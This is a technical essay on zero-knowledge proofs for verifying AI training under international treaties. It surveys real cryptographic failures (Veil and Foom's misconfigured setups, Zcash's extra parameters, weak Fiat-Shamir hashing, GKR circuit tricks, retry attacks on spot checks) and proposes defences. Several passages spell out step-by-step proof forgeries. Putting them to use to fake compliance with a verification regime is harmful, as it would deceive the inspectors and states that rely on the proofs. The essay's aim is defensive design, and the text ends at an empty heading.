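In a downgrade attack, an outsider interferes with two honest parties. A cheating state is one of the parties, so it can instead report that its equipment supports only the old version, and a signed Transcript will accurately record that report. Downgrade resilience protects both states from outsiders, but the Verifier's only protection from the Prover is its own list of accepted versions.

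Suppose the states start with one proof system and later add a better one, and researchers then learn to forge proofs in the old system. If the Verifier accepts a proof from either system, a state that wants to cheat will use the old one, and its false statements will always pass. If the Verifier requires both proofs for the same Commitments, the soundness error is no higher than that of the better system. But requiring both gives the weights two ways to leak, because either proof could reveal them. It also means producing a second proof each time, so it suits a changeover of a year or two better than permanent use.

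Proofs already on file are harder to deal with. An early date does not show that an old proof is sound, because the state may have discovered the flaw before anyone published it. The state could prove the old training run again with the new system, but only if it has kept the data. In the running example, that means storing 1,001 checkpoints of one terabyte each, or about a petabyte, plus the training data. The original Commitments must also still be binding, so the states would have to commit to the stored data again, with a newer hash function, before anyone breaks the old one.

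Outdated firmware on a chip can still produce genuine signatures. The Verifier can check the version number in each attestation report, but firmware with a serious flaw may let the state sign a false number. A chip can prevent this by deriving a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that old firmware can never access the new key. Bhargavan and colleagues call it somewhat unrealistic to expect a web server to use a different key for every mode, but a chip could derive its keys automatically. The Verifier would still need to know which keys to reject.

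The most difficult case is hardware that only one side can upgrade, perhaps because export controls keep new chips from the other. Smyslov and Patton's extension protects a connection only if both sides support it, and otherwise IKEv2 runs without it. If a treaty worked this way, a state that could not upgrade, or claimed it could not, would set the level of security for both. If the treaty instead rejected all old hardware, the state that controlled the supply of new chips could push the other into non-compliance. A compromise would be to accept old chips only in machines on a list that can shrink but not grow, cap those machines' total computing power, and physically inspect them more often.

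The history of SSLv2 is a strong argument against accepting old versions indefinitely, even though doing so preserves continuity. Aviram and colleagues recall a 1996 prediction that attacks on SSLv2 would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it, but twenty years later millions of servers still accepted it. They observe that vendors give up compatibility only in response to practical attacks, although the first signs of weakness can appear much earlier. Declaring a version obsolete does not disable it either. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) formally replaces the TLS 1.2 specification, but servers can keep accepting TLS 1.2 until their operators disable it.

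A fixed retirement date may arrive before a replacement is ready, or long after somebody has broken the old version. Fixed dates still seem the better default for a treaty, because a state that benefits from a weakness in the old version has to convince the other side to grant an extension, instead of being able to block the version's removal.

The treaty would also need a way to withdraw a version early, and a state could abuse this by falsely claiming that the other side's equipment is broken. For a proof system, the states could require the state making the claim to demonstrate the flaw by producing a valid proof of a statement that both sides know to be false. It could do this without revealing its method.

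## Can many verification proofs share one trusted setup?

The state in the running example must produce 1,000 training proofs. Every interval uses the same declared program, so all the proofs can use one common reference string (CRS). A rival state that trains with the same program could use that CRS too. Sharing saves a lot of work, but anyone who learns to forge one proof under a shared CRS can forge as many as they like.

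### What the setup has to keep secret

Most proof systems with a trusted setup use elliptic curves. Multiplying a point G on such a curve by a number s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the result, sG. The setup picks a secret number τ and publishes G, τG, τ²G and so on, up to some limit. With these points, a Prover can evaluate polynomials at τ without knowing τ.

The polynomials encode the circuit, which is the statement written as a list of equations. If the Prover's secret data satisfy the equations, two of these polynomials are identical. Otherwise they agree at only a few points, and a Prover who does not know τ has almost no chance of making them agree at τ. A Prover who knows τ can construct two different polynomials that agree at τ, and so prove a false statement.

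In a multi-party ceremony, no single participant learns τ. The first participant picks a secret t₁ and publishes t₁G, t₁²G and so on. The second multiplies these points by the powers of its own secret t₂, so that τ becomes t₁ × t₂, and each later participant does the same with its own secret. Each participant proves that it built on the previous output, then destroys its secret. Recovering τ requires all the secrets, so the setup is safe if at least one participant destroys its secret.

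zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes the two-phase trusted setup of Groth16, a widely used proof system that Jens Groth published in 2016. The first phase produces the powers of τ, which any circuit up to a maximum size can reuse. The second phase combines them with one particular circuit and adds another secret, which goes into a parameter called δ.

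### The Groth16 equation

A Groth16 proof consists of three points, A, B and C. The Verifier checks them with a pairing, a function e that takes two points and satisfies e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). It accepts the proof if

e(A, B) = e(α, β) × e(V, γ) × e(C, δ)

| Symbol | Where it comes from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | The Prover, for each proof | Encode the secret data |
| α, β | The setup | Force A, B and C to use the same secret data |
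| V | The Verifier, from the public inputs | Represents the claim |
| γ | The setup | Keeps the public inputs separate from the secret data |
| δ | The second phase | Keeps the secret data separate from the public inputs |

The public inputs are the values both sides can see. In the running example, they would be the Commitments to two checkpoints and to the data used between them. The Verifier computes V by multiplying each input by a published point and adding the results.

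The equation also shows why the second phase matters. The points α and β are public, so a forger can use them as A and B. The first two terms then cancel, leaving e(V, γ) × e(C, δ) = 1. If δ = kγ and the forger knows k, they can satisfy this for any claim by setting C = −V/k. In an honest second phase, k is the product of all the participants' secrets, so nobody knows it.

### Veil and Foom

In February 2026, two blockchain services that used snarkjs, a popular tool for Groth16, turned out to be running with k = 1. Snarkjs first sets γ and δ to the same placeholder point, and the user must then run a command that multiplies δ by a random number. Neither service had run the command, so a forger only had to set C = −V.

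Veil Cash let users deposit cryptocurrency and withdraw it privately. Around 20 February, an attacker made 29 false withdrawals of 0.1 ether each in a single transaction, emptying a pool of 2.9 ether. According to Rekt's *Default Settings*, the security firm Decurity rescued another 2.025 ether from the remaining pools, and the attacker later returned the 2.9 ether without explanation.

A few days later, security researchers took far more from Foom, a lottery. On one blockchain, a member of zkSecurity's team took about $320,000 under a public challenge that let anyone keep whatever their code could take. On another, Decurity emptied the lottery before an attacker could, returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee, according to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*.

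Published totals for Foom differ. zkSecurity gives about $1.4 million in one place and $1.5 million in another, QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) gives $1.6 million, and Rekt gives $2.26 million. Rekt's figure matches the returned money plus the fee and the challenge winnings, so by that count Foom's net loss was about $420,000.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault, because honest proofs pass whether or not δ is random. Auditors had examined Veil, but their scope excluded the contract that checked its proofs. zkSecurity concedes that the same could have happened to projects it had audited, since clients often don't share their deployment settings. A later scan of many blockchains found no other contract with this fault that held significant value.

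### Zcash's extra parameters

A properly run ceremony can still produce dangerous parameters if the specification is wrong. The cryptocurrency Zcash held its ceremony in 2016 with six participants, who destroyed the computers they had used, according to Sophos (2019). But the specification of its proof system, BCTV14, called for publishing some points that neither the Prover nor the Verifier needed. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed the problem in March 2018. Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that these points let anyone turn one valid proof into a proof for any other public input.

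*The infinite inflation glitch* sets out the algebra. Simplified to a single public input x, it works like this:

1. A proof contains a point P and a companion point aP, where a is a secret from the setup.
2. The Verifier adds P to xQ, where Q is a published point, and uses only the sum in its main checks.
3. To change the input from x to y, the forger adds (x − y)Q to P. The sum stays the same.
4. The companion must then change by (x − y)aQ. This should be impossible, because nobody knows a, but aQ was one of the extra published points.

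An AI verification system with this flaw would let a state prove one training interval honestly and then turn that proof into one about any checkpoints it chose. Some implementations of BCTV14 left out the unnecessary points, so they were safe.

Zcash's developers removed the ceremony's transcript from public view and told almost nobody about the flaw. They replaced BCTV14 with Groth16 in a planned upgrade on 28 October 2018 and announced the flaw in February 2019. It is unknown whether anyone exploited it. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that the company saw no suspiciously large transfers and believed that very few people could have found the flaw, but admitted that it could not be certain. This is fairly weak evidence that no capable state exploited the flaw, since a state could have had the necessary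 experts and kept its transfers small. Zero-knowledge proofs make the question harder to settle because they hide the details that would expose a counterfeit.

### Proofs that others can alter

Ordinary soundness is defined against a cheater who starts with only the common reference string (CRS). When many parties share a CRS, a cheater also sees other people's proofs and may be able to alter them. Groth16 proofs are malleable in this sense, because replacing the proof elements A with 2A and B with B/2 leaves the pairing e(A, B) unchanged. Anyone can therefore turn a valid proof into a different valid proof without any secret data.

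The new proof supports the same claim as the old one. But if two states must each prove that they hold the weights of an approved model, one could submit an altered copy of the other's proof, much as State B reused State A's malleable Commitment. To prevent this, the public inputs should include the name of the state and the session. The circuit must also use those inputs in its equations, because otherwise changing them might have no effect on V.

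A shared CRS also calls for a stronger form of knowledge soundness, called simulation extractability. In a UC security proof, the simulator uses the setup's trapdoor to fabricate proofs, and seeing these must not help a cheater forge a new one. Simulation extractability requires that an Extractor can recover the data behind any new proof the cheater gets accepted, even after the cheater has seen simulated proofs, including proofs of false statements.

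In *Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth's zk-SNARK*, Baghery, Kohlweiss and colleagues call simulation extractability necessary for universal composability (UC) and distinguish two versions of it. Under the strong version, any altered proof counts as new, which rules out malleability. Groth16 satisfies the weak version, under which a proof counts as new only if its statement is new. The weak version should be enough for a treaty if the Verifier tracks statements rather than the proofs' exact bytes.

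### One ceremony for two rivals

If two rival states both contribute to both phases, neither has to trust the other to destroy its secrets. State A knows that it destroyed its own, so State B cannot recover the setup's secrets and use them to forge proofs, even if B kept its share. B has the same assurance about A. This assurance is unusually strong for an arrangement between adversaries, but it depends on each state's own security. If B's spies copied A's secrets before A destroyed them, B could forge proofs without A being able to tell.

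A third state that did not take part would have to trust that A and B were not colluding. It could avoid this by contributing too. Adding participants does no harm as long as somebody checks each contribution.

The Verifier could also run the whole setup alone, so that it knows the Prover has none of the secrets. Fuchsbauer proves, under a plausible hardness assumption, that Groth's scheme stays zero-knowledge even if the CRS is chosen maliciously. The proofs would therefore not leak the Prover's weights, provided the Prover checks that the CRS has the right structure. But a Verifier that kept the secrets could forge proofs in the Prover's name, so the proofs would be worthless in a dispute before other countries. That alone seems to justify the extra effort of a joint ceremony.

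### When the training program changes

If the state changes its training program, it can reuse the powers of τ as long as the new circuit fits within their size limit. But Groth16 needs a new second phase, and the other state has to take part again. The other state could delay this work by refusing, and it would have to see the new circuit, which may reveal the model's architecture. The old parameters also remain valid for the old circuit, so the Verifier must stop accepting them.

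Other systems avoid some or all of this:

| System | Setup | After a change of program | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Two phases, the second for one circuit | Repeat the second phase | 128 bytes |
| Plonk | One universal, updatable phase | Keep the CRS and compute new keys publicly | About 500 bytes |
| STARKs | None | Compute new parameters publicly | Typically tens of kilobytes or more |

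A universal setup works for every circuit up to a size limit. If it is also updatable, new participants can contribute later, so a state that joined the treaty in its tenth year could add its own secret and rely on proofs made from then on. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) built on Sonic, an earlier universal and updatable system, and greatly reduced the Prover's computation. In *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, Sefranek found and fixed a flaw in the zero-knowledge part of Plonk's original specification, which until then had only an informal security argument.

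Transparent systems, such as STARKs, have no secret setup. Their proofs are larger, which matters on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte, but matters much less to an inspectorate, since a thousand proofs of 100 kilobytes each total only 100 megabytes. If the Prover can handle the computation, a transparent system looks like the better choice for a treaty.

Avoiding a trusted setup removes only one source of forgery, though. Zcash later adopted Halo, which needs no trusted setup, for a part of its system called Orchard. In May 2026 the security engineer Taylor Hornby, working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found that the Orchard circuit lacked a necessary constraint. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby used the flaw to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a test network. The flaw had existed since May 2022, and again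 cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone exploited it. The paper proposes moving coins to a new pool and counting them so that no more can leave Orchard than entered, but a training proof has no such total to check.

Transparent systems may also stay secure for longer. In a trusted setup, the published points still determine the secrets after every participant has destroyed them, and only the difficulty of the mathematics stops anyone from working them out. A large quantum computer could work them out, and researchers have already used a Groth16 proof to show that they have a quantum circuit for a key step in attacking a common elliptic curve (Symbolic Software, 2026). The US National Security Agency has urged an immediate move to stronger encryption after AI companies privately disclosed new weaknesses in current systems, though government agencies see no immediate and widespread threat,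 according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These risks are still a good reason to avoid setups based on elliptic curves for an agreement meant to last decades.

### What a Verifier can check for itself

Comparing γ with δ is quick and would have exposed the fault in Veil and Foom, but it is a weak test. If somebody had set δ to 2γ, the two points would differ and a forger could still use C = −V/2. The better test is to check the whole ceremony transcript, confirming that it includes the Verifier's own contribution and that every later contribution builds on the Verifier's.

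The Verifier can also recompute the starting point of the second phase from the agreed circuit to confirm that the parameters belong to that circuit. It can compare the published points with the list in the security proof and reject any extras. This check would have caught the Zcash flaw if BCTV14 had had a complete proof. Finally, the Verifier should compare the parameters in its inspection equipment with the ceremony's output and test the installed equipment with known forgeries, because a sound ceremony gives no protection if the equipment uses different parameters.

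No test can show that the other participants destroyed their secrets, which is why the Verifier needs to contribute one of its own.

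## How can a sound interactive proof become forgeable when it is turned into a file?

Most proof systems, with or without a trusted setup, start as interactive protocols in which the Verifier sends random challenges. This is awkward between states because the Verifier would have to be online for all 1,000 training proofs, and a third state reading the log later could not tell whether the other two had agreed on the challenges beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, published in 1986, lets the Prover compute each challenge by hashing the Transcript so far. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check.

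The Prover now plays both parts. If the hash leaves something out, the Prover can still change it after seeing the challenge.

### A Schnorr proof, live and on file

A Schnorr proof shows that the Prover knows the secret number x that produces a public point X = xG. The Prover sends R = rG for a random r, receives a random challenge c and replies with s = r + cx. The Verifier then checks that sG = R + cX. The blind signatures that could be forged using 256 open sessions use the same equations.

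The protocol is secure because the Prover must send R before it learns c. If it knew c in advance, it could pick any s and set R = sG − cX without knowing x. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same R could compute x from the two answers.

In the file version, c is a hash. The strong form of the transformation hashes the statement together with the Prover's message, so c = H(X, R). The weak form hashes only the message, so c = H(R). A forger who is free to choose X can then cheat in two lines:

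1. Pick any point R and any number s, and compute c = H(R).
2. Set X = (sG − R)/c.

These values satisfy sG = R + cX, so the proof passes. If the forger picked R without knowing r, it doesn't know x either. Under the strong form, any change to X also changes c, so the equation no longer holds.

The forger has to accept whatever X comes out, so the weak form is safe when X is fixed in advance, as with a registered signing key. But in AI verification, the state chooses much of the statement, including the Commitments to its checkpoints and data.

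### An election with too many votes

*How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) showed that the weak form left Helios, an online voting system, open to attack. A Belgian university had used Helios to elect its president, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had used it to elect its board.

A Helios voter encrypts a 1 or a 0 for each candidate and proves that each ciphertext holds one of those two values. The officials add up the ciphertexts and decrypt only the total. Corrupt officials working with one voter could compute the proof first and then solve for an election key that made it valid. A single ciphertext could then hold 500 votes, or minus 500, with a valid proof that it held 0 or 1. Nobody could distinguish this proof from an honest one. The attack worked for only one ciphertext per election, because the key depended on the hash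 in that proof.

The attack worked against the version of Helios then in use. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that it could not have changed the result of the Belgian election or the IACR's 2010 election, where voters could choose only a limited number of candidates. Their repair adds the missing items to the hash without making the system less efficient. They also proved that the strong form gives simulation extractability for three-move protocols like Schnorr's, if the hash function behaves like a random oracle.

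### The same mistake in newer systems

The warning did not prevent the mistake from spreading. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) found 36 weak implementations across 12 modern proof systems. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, a talk on this survey of more than 75 implementations, explained how the forgery works for Plonk. The forger fills in the rest of the proof arbitrarily, which reduces the Verifier's check to one equation:

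P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₖLₖ = T

Here the P's are the public inputs, and the forger already knows all the L's and T. The forger can choose all but one of the public inputs and solve for the remaining one.

On Dusk, a blockchain with private payments, the last input could be a random-looking number that marks a coin as spent. A forger could have created a coin worth a trillion units without any value looking odd. Dusk deployed a patch in April 2022, about three weeks after the researchers reported the flaw. Incognito, another blockchain, launched in November 2019 and did not patch a similar flaw until May 2023.

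A state could use the same trick in the running example. It could train on forbidden data between two real checkpoints, commit to both checkpoints, and then solve for the data Commitment, which would look as random as a genuine one. Making the state publish its Commitments before its proofs would not help, because it could prepare both before publishing either. The Verifier could expose the cheating by asking the state to open the data Commitment, but the proof was meant to make that unnecessary.

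Programmers made these errors partly because of the papers they worked from, some of which do not specify the transformation at all. According to Dao and colleagues, the papers on Plonk and on Bulletproofs, another widely used system, both specified it wrongly at first. The Bulletproofs paper dates from 2018 and was corrected in April 2022, the month Trail of Bits published *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022).

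### Six more systems in 2025 and 2026

The hash must cover the public inputs and any other values that the Prover supplies and the Verifier's equations use. *Unfaithful claims*, a report by Sheoran and Wik from the security firm OtterSec, describes six systems whose hashes omitted one kind of value or the other. Most are zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly and produced a stated output.

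| System | Values missing from the hash | What a forger has to solve | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums of polynomials | A few linear equations | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's lookup total | A few linear equations | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output | Equations with fractions | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | One linear equation with hundreds of unknown bits | 29 December 2025 |
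| Expander | Public inputs | Linear equations | January 2026 |
| Ceno | Results from read, write and lookup records | One linear equation and one product, which give a quadratic | 5 March 2026 |

Jolt relies on a protocol called sumcheck, in which the Prover claims that the values of a polynomial add up to H. In the simplest case, each round works with a straight line g for which g(0) + g(1) must equal the current claim. To save space, the Prover sends only a = g(0), and the Verifier works out the slope as H − 2a. The Verifier then picks a random r, and the next claim is

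g(r) = a(1 − 2r) + rH

The next claim is linear in H. Suppose that a is 3, the hash gives r = 5, and the next claim has to be 23 to pass the remaining checks. If the hash input leaves out H, the forger can solve −27 + 5H = 23 and write H = 10 into the proof. More rounds don't prevent this, because the final claim is still linear in the original H. When the hash input includes H, writing 10 changes r, and the solution no longer works.

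The missing values in Nexus are lookup totals. When the processor part of a virtual machine reads a number from memory, the memory part must have a matching record. Each part turns its records into fractions and adds them up, and the totals of all parts must sum to zero. A forger who can change a total after seeing the challenges can make the sum zero even when a record is false.

Each repair took only a line or two of code. According to Sheoran and Wik, programmers keep making the mistake because modern systems consist of layers, and each layer's programmers assume that another layer hashes a given value. Hashing also takes time, which tempts programmers to leave out values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests miss the flaw because they run an honest Prover.

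One remedy is to have the software hash every value automatically as the Prover sends it. But public inputs often reach the Verifier separately, so this method can miss them, as it did in Binius64. Dao and colleagues propose a tool called Decree, in which the designer lists all the inputs and challenges in advance, and the program stops with an error if one is missing. A treaty could include such a list, and both states could compare it with the code.

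*VRMaaS* (2026) describes an AI verification prototype that already takes this precaution. The prototype proves the scores of a reward model, which rates another model's answers during training. Before each challenge, it hashes the Commitment to the reward model's weights along with identifiers for the request, the Verifier and the configuration. This also provides evidence binding, since a proof made for one Verifier or request will fail for another.

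### A flaw introduced after the audit

Starknet, a blockchain system with about $400 million in user assets, relies on a proof system called stwo-cairo. Sun (2026) reports in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that one of stwo-cairo's lookup totals was missing from the hash, as in Nexus. The auditing software forged a proof of an incorrect multiplication, and the unmodified verifiers accepted it. Sun's company, Axiom, reported the flaw on 5 June 2026, and Starknet's developers soon fixed it.

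Sun first wrote that the flaw had been there since the code became public and that zkSecurity's audit had missed it. A correction in August 2026 withdrew both claims. The July 2025 version that zkSecurity audited did hash the total. Programmers introduced the flaw in June 2026, when they reorganised the code and also dropped a length check that the audit had relied on.

An audit therefore covers only the version the auditors read. Under a treaty, each state would need to approve every later change to the Verifier's software, even changes meant only to tidy it up.

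No user assets were at risk, because only an authorised prover can submit proofs to Starknet. That safeguard would give no protection in AI verification, where the authorised prover is the state that may be cheating.

### Valid parts that do not fit together

A later flaw in Jolt came from a missing equality check rather than a value missing from the hash. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a shortcut that replaces several sumcheck rounds with one larger polynomial. The Verifier should have evaluated this polynomial at the challenge and used the result as the starting claim for the rest of the proof. Instead, it read the starting claim from the proof without checking that it matched that result.

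The first part of a proof could then be valid for one claim and the second part for another. In the demonstration, a program returned its input, 1333337, but the Verifier accepted a proof that the output was 1333338. The flaw affected the version of Jolt that does not hide the Prover's data, and a single comparison fixed it. The throwaway-dataset cheat in the running example works in much the same way.

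The Last Challenge Attack targets another shortcut. A Plonk verifier must check two equations involving two points in the proof, W₁ and W₂. To save time, it multiplies the second equation by a random number u, adds it to the first, and checks only the sum. If the Prover can't predict u when choosing W₁ and W₂, the errors in two false equations will almost certainly not cancel.

*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes a verifier that hashed the whole statement but left W₁ and W₂ out of the hash for u. If u is 7, a forger can make the first equation wrong by −7 and the second by 1, and the errors cancel. To do this, the forger solves two linear equations for W₁ and W₂, which is almost always possible, and can then forge a proof for any public input. The researchers found the flaw in September 2023, in a verifier for the blockchain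 Linea that was not yet in use. The maintainers of gnark, the underlying software library, published a fix the next month. Programmers may have thought that u needed less care because only the Verifier uses it.

In most of these cases, researchers found the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it, but faults in proof software do cause losses. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) reports that Payy, a payment protocol, lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. The bug was in the proof system underneath Payy's circuit, and the circuit itself was correct.

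### Forging a proof when the hash covers everything

Security proofs for the strong form usually treat the hash function as a random oracle. But a real hash function is a short program, which the circuit being proved can also run. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) uses this to break a standard argument based on the GKR (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) protocol. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on protocols designed to fail.

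GKR checks a circuit layer by layer, starting from the output. Suppose the claimed output is two numbers. The Verifier treats them as the values of a straight line at 0 and 1, and computes the line's value at a random point r. The rest of the protocol checks that the line for the real output has the same value at r. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false output passes only if r is the crossing point.

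In the file version, r is a hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and a Commitment to the Prover's secret input. The forger builds a circuit that does the following:

1. It reads its secret input as if it were a circuit digest.
2. It commits to that input and computes γ, the challenge that would result from this digest, this Commitment and the claimed output (0, 0).
3. It outputs γ and γ − 1.

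The circuit's two outputs always differ by one, so (0, 0) is impossible. But the line through the real outputs is γ − X, which is zero only at X = γ. The forger uses the circuit's own digest as the secret input. The circuit computes the same challenge as the Verifier, so r equals γ, and the false claim matches the line at the only point the Verifier tests. The forger completes the rest of the proof honestly, and the Verifier always accepts.

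The circuit has to take its own digest as an input, because writing the digest into the circuit would change the digest. The circuit must also be deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment. The attack works for any hash function because the forger designs the circuit for the one in use.

Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to add a backdoor to almost any circuit. The altered circuit gives the same output as the original for every input, so testing it would not reveal the backdoor, but the forger can prove one false output of their choice.

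In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to lead to real attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. Khovratovich and colleagues reply in effect that a proof system should be sound for every circuit. They add that circuits that compute these functions are common in practice, because some systems use one proof to check another.

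An attack that needs a contrived circuit is more worrying when a cheating state writes the circuit. The other state could generate the circuit from agreed source code and limit its depth so that the circuit cannot compute the hash. Expander, which uses GKR, has added similar protections, but nobody has proved that they are enough. Values missing from the hash input still look like the greater danger, because exploiting them requires no special circuit and dozens of implementations have had this flaw.

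### Retrying in private

Even when an interactive proof is correctly transformed into a file, a cheating Prover can change its first message, hash again, and discard the failed attempts, which the Verifier would have seen in a live protocol.

For many protocols this advantage is modest. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* (Attema, Fehr and Klooß, 2023) bounds it for special-sound protocols, in which enough accepted answers to different challenges reveal the Prover's secret (two for Schnorr). If the error of the live protocol is κ, a cheater who computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most (Q + 1) × κ, however many rounds there are. *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, ..., Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) extends this bound to a wider class and shows that it is essentially tight. An error of 2^−40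 may be fine for a live inspection but offers little protection against a state that can compute 2^40 hashes. With an error of 2^−128, even a cheater who computes 2^80 hashes has only about a 2^−48 chance of success.

Other protocols lose far more security when they are turned into a file. Suppose a proof consists of twenty rounds in sequence, and a cheater can prepare for only one of two possible challenges in each. In the live version, the cheater gets a false statement accepted about once in a million attempts. In the file version, a hash supplies the challenges, so the cheater can retry round 1 until the hash gives the challenge it prepared for, then do the same for each later round. Each round takes two tries on average, so the whole forgery takes about 40 hashes. If the rounds run in parallel and one hash supplies all twenty challenges, the cheater has to get them all right at once,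 which takes about a million hashes. Sequential rounds are therefore much less secure than parallel rounds in a file, although they are the safer choice in a live inspection.

Parallel copies are less effective when each copy has several rounds of challenges. In a typical protocol of this type, one lucky challenge in any round is enough to cheat in that copy. With four rounds, the cheater can retry the first until it is lucky in a quarter of the copies, retry the second for another quarter, and so on. For t copies with μ rounds of challenges each, Attema and colleagues put the chance of success at about

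½ × Q^μ × κ^t / μ^(μ+t)

A live protocol with eight copies, four rounds per copy and an error of 2^−16 per copy has a total error of 2^−128. Once the proof is a file, a cheater who computes 2^32 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer minutes, succeeds with a probability of about 2^−25, or one in 34 million. The milder bound gives 2^−96 for the same number of hashes. With 64 times as many hashes, the cheater's chance is about one half.

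Spot checks on training are especially vulnerable to retries. With 50 false intervals, as in the earlier spot-check example, 100 random draws miss all of them 0.6 per cent of the time. A state that derives the draws from a hash of its own Commitments can change one irrelevant byte and try again, succeeding after about 170 attempts on average. With 300 draws it needs about 5 million attempts, which is still easy. To force it to make 2^80 attempts, the inspectors would have to draw about 650 different intervals. Much less checking would be needed if the Verifier chose the intervals at random after the state had logged its Commitments, because the state would get only one attempt. The proof for each interval can still be a file, as long as its own error is small enough to withstand retries.

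## Does a chain of proofs over a long training run stay sound?

The state in the running example sends 1,000 proof files, one for each training interval. The Verifier has to check every file and confirm that each interval starts at the checkpoint where the previous one ended. If the state instead proved every update to the weights separately, a long run might need a million files. Recursive composition replaces these files with one short proof. At each step, the state proves that the step is correct and that it holds a valid proof for all the earlier steps.

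### A proof that covers another proof

Valiant (2008), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, imagined a computation that takes many generations to finish. Each generation passes on the current result with a short proof that all the work so far is correct, because without that proof the next generation might abandon the project. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation (IVC).

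In training, the current result is the model's weights. Each step takes the old weights and a batch of data and produces new weights. The circuit for the step checks the following:

1. The declared program turns the old weights and the batch into the new weights.
2. The previous proof is valid.
3. The previous proof ends with the weights that this step starts from.

Training suits this method because every step runs the same program, so one circuit can be used for the whole run. The state does not have to decide in advance how long to train, and the proof is no larger after a million steps than after ten.

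The chain doesn't prove where the initial weights came from. If they came from a model that the state trained on forbidden data, the proof of every later step can still be valid. The two states could prevent this by deriving the initial weights from an agreed random seed.

IVC also needs knowledge soundness. Short proofs are arguments, so valid proofs of false statements exist, and the system is secure only because nobody can find them. Proving that a valid earlier proof exists is as worthless as proving that two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest exist, so the state has to prove that it had the earlier proof. Valiant compares this to the difference between knowing that a reasonable person is convinced and knowing only that such a person could be convinced, perhaps by a trick.

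In 2010, Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer extended the idea from a single line of steps to a network of computers and called the result proof-carrying data. Every message carries a short proof that all the work behind it followed a fixed rule. *Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a rule that each computer runs only programs signed by the system administrator. Proof-carrying data fits large training runs, in which many machines process different data and then combine their updates. The machine that combines them would check the proofs on the incoming messages and attach a new proof to its result.

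### What training proofs can reach

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built Kaizen, an early system of this kind. They tested it on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs, but still took 22 minutes to prove each training iteration. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, later needed 70.1 seconds to prove each iteration for a slightly larger network of a different type, which processes text one character at a time.

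| | Kaizen | SUMMER |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 million | 12 million |
| Proving time per iteration | 22 minutes | 70.1 seconds |
| Time for 10,000 iterations | About 5 months | About 8 days |
| Size of the final proof | 1.36 megabytes | 165 kilobytes |
| Time to check it | 103 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |

The Verifier's work is already negligible, but the Prover's is far too great for a frontier model. If SUMMER's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a single training iteration of a model with 1.2 trillion parameters would take about 81 days on the same hardware. Frontier training also uses much larger batches.

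*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof for fine-tuning a large language model, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. The prototype by Akgül and colleagues also covers fine-tuning.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques, and they avoid the chain. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model scores on them. For the operations they measured, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time does not depend on how long training lasted. The proof covers the model's performance but not how the state trained it, so a model trained on forbidden data could still pass.

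A chain also repeats any mistake in its circuit at every step. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large number. If that number were 101, 60 + 60 would equal 19, and a cheater could make a huge value look small. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, warn that a dishonest trainer can exploit this overflow to pass off a model the declared program did not produce. Their system, for models made of decision trees, checks that every intermediate value stays within its permitted range.

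Rounding causes another problem. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, whose results can differ between chips and compilers, so there is no single correct sequence of weights to check. Melissaris and colleagues used fixed-point numbers instead, which changed the accuracy of their models by less than 1 per cent. A treaty could instead accept any result within a small tolerance, but a cheating state could then choose rounding errors that add up over a million steps.

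### One Extractor inside another

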